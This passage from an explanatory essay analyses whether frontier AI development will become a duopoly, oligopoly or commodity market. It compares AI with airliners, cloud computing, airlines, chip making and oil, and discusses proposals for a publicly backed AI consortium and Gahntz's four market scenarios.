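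Customers have a reason to prevent a monopoly. Newsbeast reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the greatest worry would be a single dominant company, partly because government agencies need to compare prices. Large buyers might pay a little more to keep a second supplier in business. They would gain from a third one too, so their interest in avoiding a monopoly doesn't specifically favor a duopoly.

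Leaders could also discourage newcomers by keeping better models in reserve. Suppose a newcomer spends $10 billion to match the best models on sale. The leaders then release something better and cut the price of their old models, so the newcomer cannot recover its money. If investors expect this, they won't fund the newcomer. The threat would deter entry much as Boeing's head start does in Krugman's example of the 150-seat jet. But it would protect every developer that keeps up with the frontier, whether there are two or five.

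Nothing in AI protects the leaders for as long as certification and slow product cycles protect Boeing and Airbus. An AI duopoly could form if costs outgrew sales, but a competitor with a better method and enough compute could still threaten its members.

### Could governments build an Airbus for AI?

Tan and colleagues propose that countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the UK combine their national AI efforts in a Public AI Company. Each would contribute a public laboratory or a private developer, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. The members would train models together, share compute and sell access through one API. Each country would then adapt the models to its own languages and run them in local data centers.

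Abecassis and colleagues propose a similar partnership, mainly so that its members would not have to depend on the United States or China. A foreign supplier could cut off access to its models or keep the best ones for its own country. Countries that avoided foreign models because of this risk could fall behind economically and militarily.

Airbus had decades of public support, experienced manufacturers to combine and airlines at home that might buy its jets. An AI consortium would have trouble getting the equivalent of all three.

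EU commitments to AI computing total more than €20 billion, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Anthropic must pay roughly three times as much under its existing contracts in the year to September 2027 alone. The European plans include five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100 chips. With 100,000 chips per site, the five sites together would match that only if each chip did the work of 2.4 H100s.

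A consortium might still train a good model with this much compute. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. But they reject a strategy of following the leaders cheaply, arguing that the leaders will use their revenue to pull ahead and that governments may stop companies from publishing the most capable models. The revenue argument also applies to a new consortium, which would fall behind unless governments made up for the revenue it lacked.

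Combining AI companies would also be harder than combining the aircraft makers that formed Airbus. Airbus's members could build separate parts of a plane, with France responsible for avionics and final assembly, Germany for the fuselage, the UK for the wings and Spain for the tail. Tan and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly specialize in stages such as initial training, fine-tuning and evaluation. But wings and tails can be built at the same time, whereas developers can't finish fine-tuning a model until its initial training ends. Handovers between companies could therefore cause delays that a single company would avoid.

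The potential members have also had limited success with customers. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market. Talent is more promising, since Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But some of them have moved to American companies, and the consortium would have to persuade them to leave.

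Airbus had few home customers, and some had close ties to their governments. Governments have less influence over the hundreds of millions of people and businesses that use AI, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. But governments could buy the consortium's models for ministries, schools and hospitals, and companies with sensitive data might also prefer a supplier under local law. These customers could support a developer in its home market without making it a serious competitor elsewhere, as has happened so far with COMAC.

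The biggest difficulty is that models become outdated quickly. Airbus delivered only 57 A300s in the first five years, but it could still sell the same jet when demand improved. A leading AI developer that released a model every eight weeks would bring out more than 30 in five years. An AI consortium that started slowly would need public money for one new model after another.

Tan and colleagues propose a much cheaper start. They think a team of ten could build a first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 worth of computing. That would pay for around 100,000 hours of chip use, compared with the 2.788 million hours DeepSeek reported for V3. The project could test demand and cooperation between members, but it would provide little evidence of whether the consortium could reach the frontier.

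They would also set milestones and close the company if it missed them, which would limit the cost to taxpayers. They want to avoid repeating Europe's experience with Northvolt, a battery maker that went bankrupt, and Gaia-X, a troubled cloud project. But Airbus might not have passed a strict test after five years, so governments would have to decide how long to support the company before they knew whether the project was working.

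A successful AI consortium would probably do less to lower prices than Airbus did. Airbus helped European airlines by forcing Boeing to charge less, but open-weight models already hold down the price of older AI capabilities. The case for a public developer therefore depends more on secure access to advanced models, which is valuable even if the developer never makes a profit.

### Cloud computing

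Amodei told Patel that network effects usually create monopolies, such as Facebook, while high entry costs create markets with a few companies, such as cloud computing. AI has high entry costs and only weak network effects, so he expects it to resemble cloud computing, with three or four companies.

Cloud computing is a better guide than airliners to how many frontier AI developers might survive, because the causes of concentration in cloud computing and AI match fairly well. Both industries need huge investments and scarce skills, and a newcomer to either would have to share the market with established companies that can cut their prices. Unlike airliner manufacturing, neither depends on certification or on selling one design for decades.

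The cloud comparison is a less reliable guide to AI developers' profits. Amodei thinks they could be more profitable than cloud providers because models differ more than cloud services do. But Narayanan and Kapur attribute much of the cloud's profitability to lock-in. Customers come to rely on services that one provider manages, pay fees to move their data elsewhere and commit to spending a certain amount. A customer that only rents access to a model can leave much more easily.

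Patel also questioned whether developers could ever stop spending heavily on new models. A company that stopped training would soon lose its margins, because competitors would have better models. Amodei replied that spending must level off eventually because it can't keep growing faster than the economy. For example, if spending on compute starts at 1% of the economy and triples every year while the economy grows by 20% a year, that spending would reach 100% of the economy after about five years.

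The current growth has a limit, but reaching it wouldn't guarantee profits. Developers would still have to replace their models regularly. If research costs stayed high and models became more alike, developers could earn less than cloud providers even with the same number of competitors.

Amodei said his forecast could turn out wrong if AI learns to build new AI models by itself, because the necessary expertise may become available to everyone. He thinks the same would then happen in the rest of the economy, leaving few companies in any industry with a lasting advantage. Even with that expertise, newcomers might still need a lot of compute, which would remain a barrier.

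### Airlines

Airlines have often done worse than jet makers. American airlines have lost a combined $37 billion since deregulation in 1978, according to figures cited in *First Class, Business, Coach*. The essay attributes the losses to expensive planes, low ticket prices and passengers who readily switch to a cheaper airline. It describes a similar pattern in AI, where idle chips waste money much as parked planes do and the price per token keeps falling.

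Narayanan and Kapur put airlines' typical net profit at 2% to 4% of revenue. They calculate that if AI companies had a 5% margin and needed to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of infrastructure investment in five years, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output.

Low profits have hurt investors in many kinds of infrastructure, but the reasons vary. Narayanan and Kapur say that companies expanded network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Prices then collapsed, and telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. Narayanan and Kapur see competition as the main danger for AI too. But their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railroads, electric utilities and telecom companies kept so little of the value they created.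 If he is right, those industries are a weaker guide to the future of AI companies, whose prices governments don't control.

The airline comparison fits market entry poorly. *Building LLMs is probably not going be a brilliant business* points out that a new airline can borrow against its planes, which keep their value, and hire staff that other companies have trained. A frontier developer can't borrow much against a training run, and far fewer people know how to manage one.

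Airlines are a better model for the sale of older AI capabilities, which many companies can provide. *First Class, Business, Coach* predicts that a small group of customers will keep paying for the best models while most settle for cheaper ones, though it says the small group may bring in a disproportionate share of revenue. This is already happening on OpenRouter, where closed models handle a minority of tokens but earn most of the revenue.

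US law keeps foreign airlines off domestic routes, but Chinese AI developers can compete for American customers. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from less than 2% to more than 45% in about a year, although their share of the wider market is probably smaller.

### Chip manufacturing

Chip manufacturing is the best example of how rising costs can narrow a market. Each generation of factories costs more than the last, so fewer companies can afford to continue. According to a discussion published by Interconnects, an AI newsletter, Morris Chang, the founder of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, recognized that this would eventually lead to a natural monopoly. TSMC now has a near-monopoly on manufacturing the most advanced chips, according to Narayanan and Kapur.

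Training costs in AI are rising quickly too. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about 13 times as much in 2028 as in 2025. Some companies have already dropped out, including Inflection, Adept and Character.ai.

But AI developers can catch up in ways that chip makers can't. Anyone with enough computers can download an open-weight model and improve it. Developers with enough money can also try to recover after poor results, as Meta has with Muse Wonder. If companies like Meta stop trying to return to the frontier, the comparison with chip manufacturing will become more convincing.

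### Oil and Gahntz's four scenarios

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four scenarios for the AI market, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive one. He compares two of them with generic drugs and crude oil. The table adds the industries discussed above to the scenarios whose assumptions they fit.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Similar industries |
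|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Generic drugs |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Crude oil, airlines |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Little | Specialist suppliers |
| Big AI | No | A lot | Cloud computing, chip manufacturing, airliners |

Brent is a type of crude oil whose price serves as a benchmark. In that scenario, customers buy AI from whichever company charges least, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to produce it. The industry could be highly concentrated without any one developer having much control over prices. Gahntz expects most of the value to go to the owners of infrastructure.

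The oil industry is a good comparison for AI only if the leading models become nearly interchangeable. An oil company can also rely on past investments for longer than an AI developer can, because a barrel from an old field can be as useful as one from a new field, while customers pay much less for answers from an old model.

The disagreements over AI's future are largely about Gahntz's two questions. Amodei's forecast fits Big AI, since he expects high entry costs and lasting differences between models. Narayanan and Kapur expect models to be interchangeable and to face competition from cheaper ones. Under their forecast, selling models on their own would be closer to Brent Crude AI or Generic AI, depending on how much capital developers need. Their forecast for agents is different, because customers may find agents hard to replace even if the underlying models are alike.

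In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, general-purpose models are largely interchangeable, but some developers keep an advantage in certain fields because they have their own data and close ties to an industry. For example, a manufacturer with years of machine records might help build a better model for its factories than a general-purpose developer could. Gahntz considers this Europe's strongest scenario because of its industrial base.

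Different parts of the market can be in different scenarios at once. The frontier is closest to Big AI today, since it requires a lot of capital and customers pay extra for the best models. Routine work is closer to Generic AI, because many companies can offer last year's capabilities. A capability can move from one scenario to another within a year or two as followers catch up, unless a developer has built it into a product that customers can't easily leave.

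Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the high valuations of frontier developers. Chip and cloud companies do well in all four scenarios, and each scenario risks excessive concentration somewhere in the industry. He therefore recommends policies that would help in most of them, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and using public purchasing to support alternatives to the largest companies.
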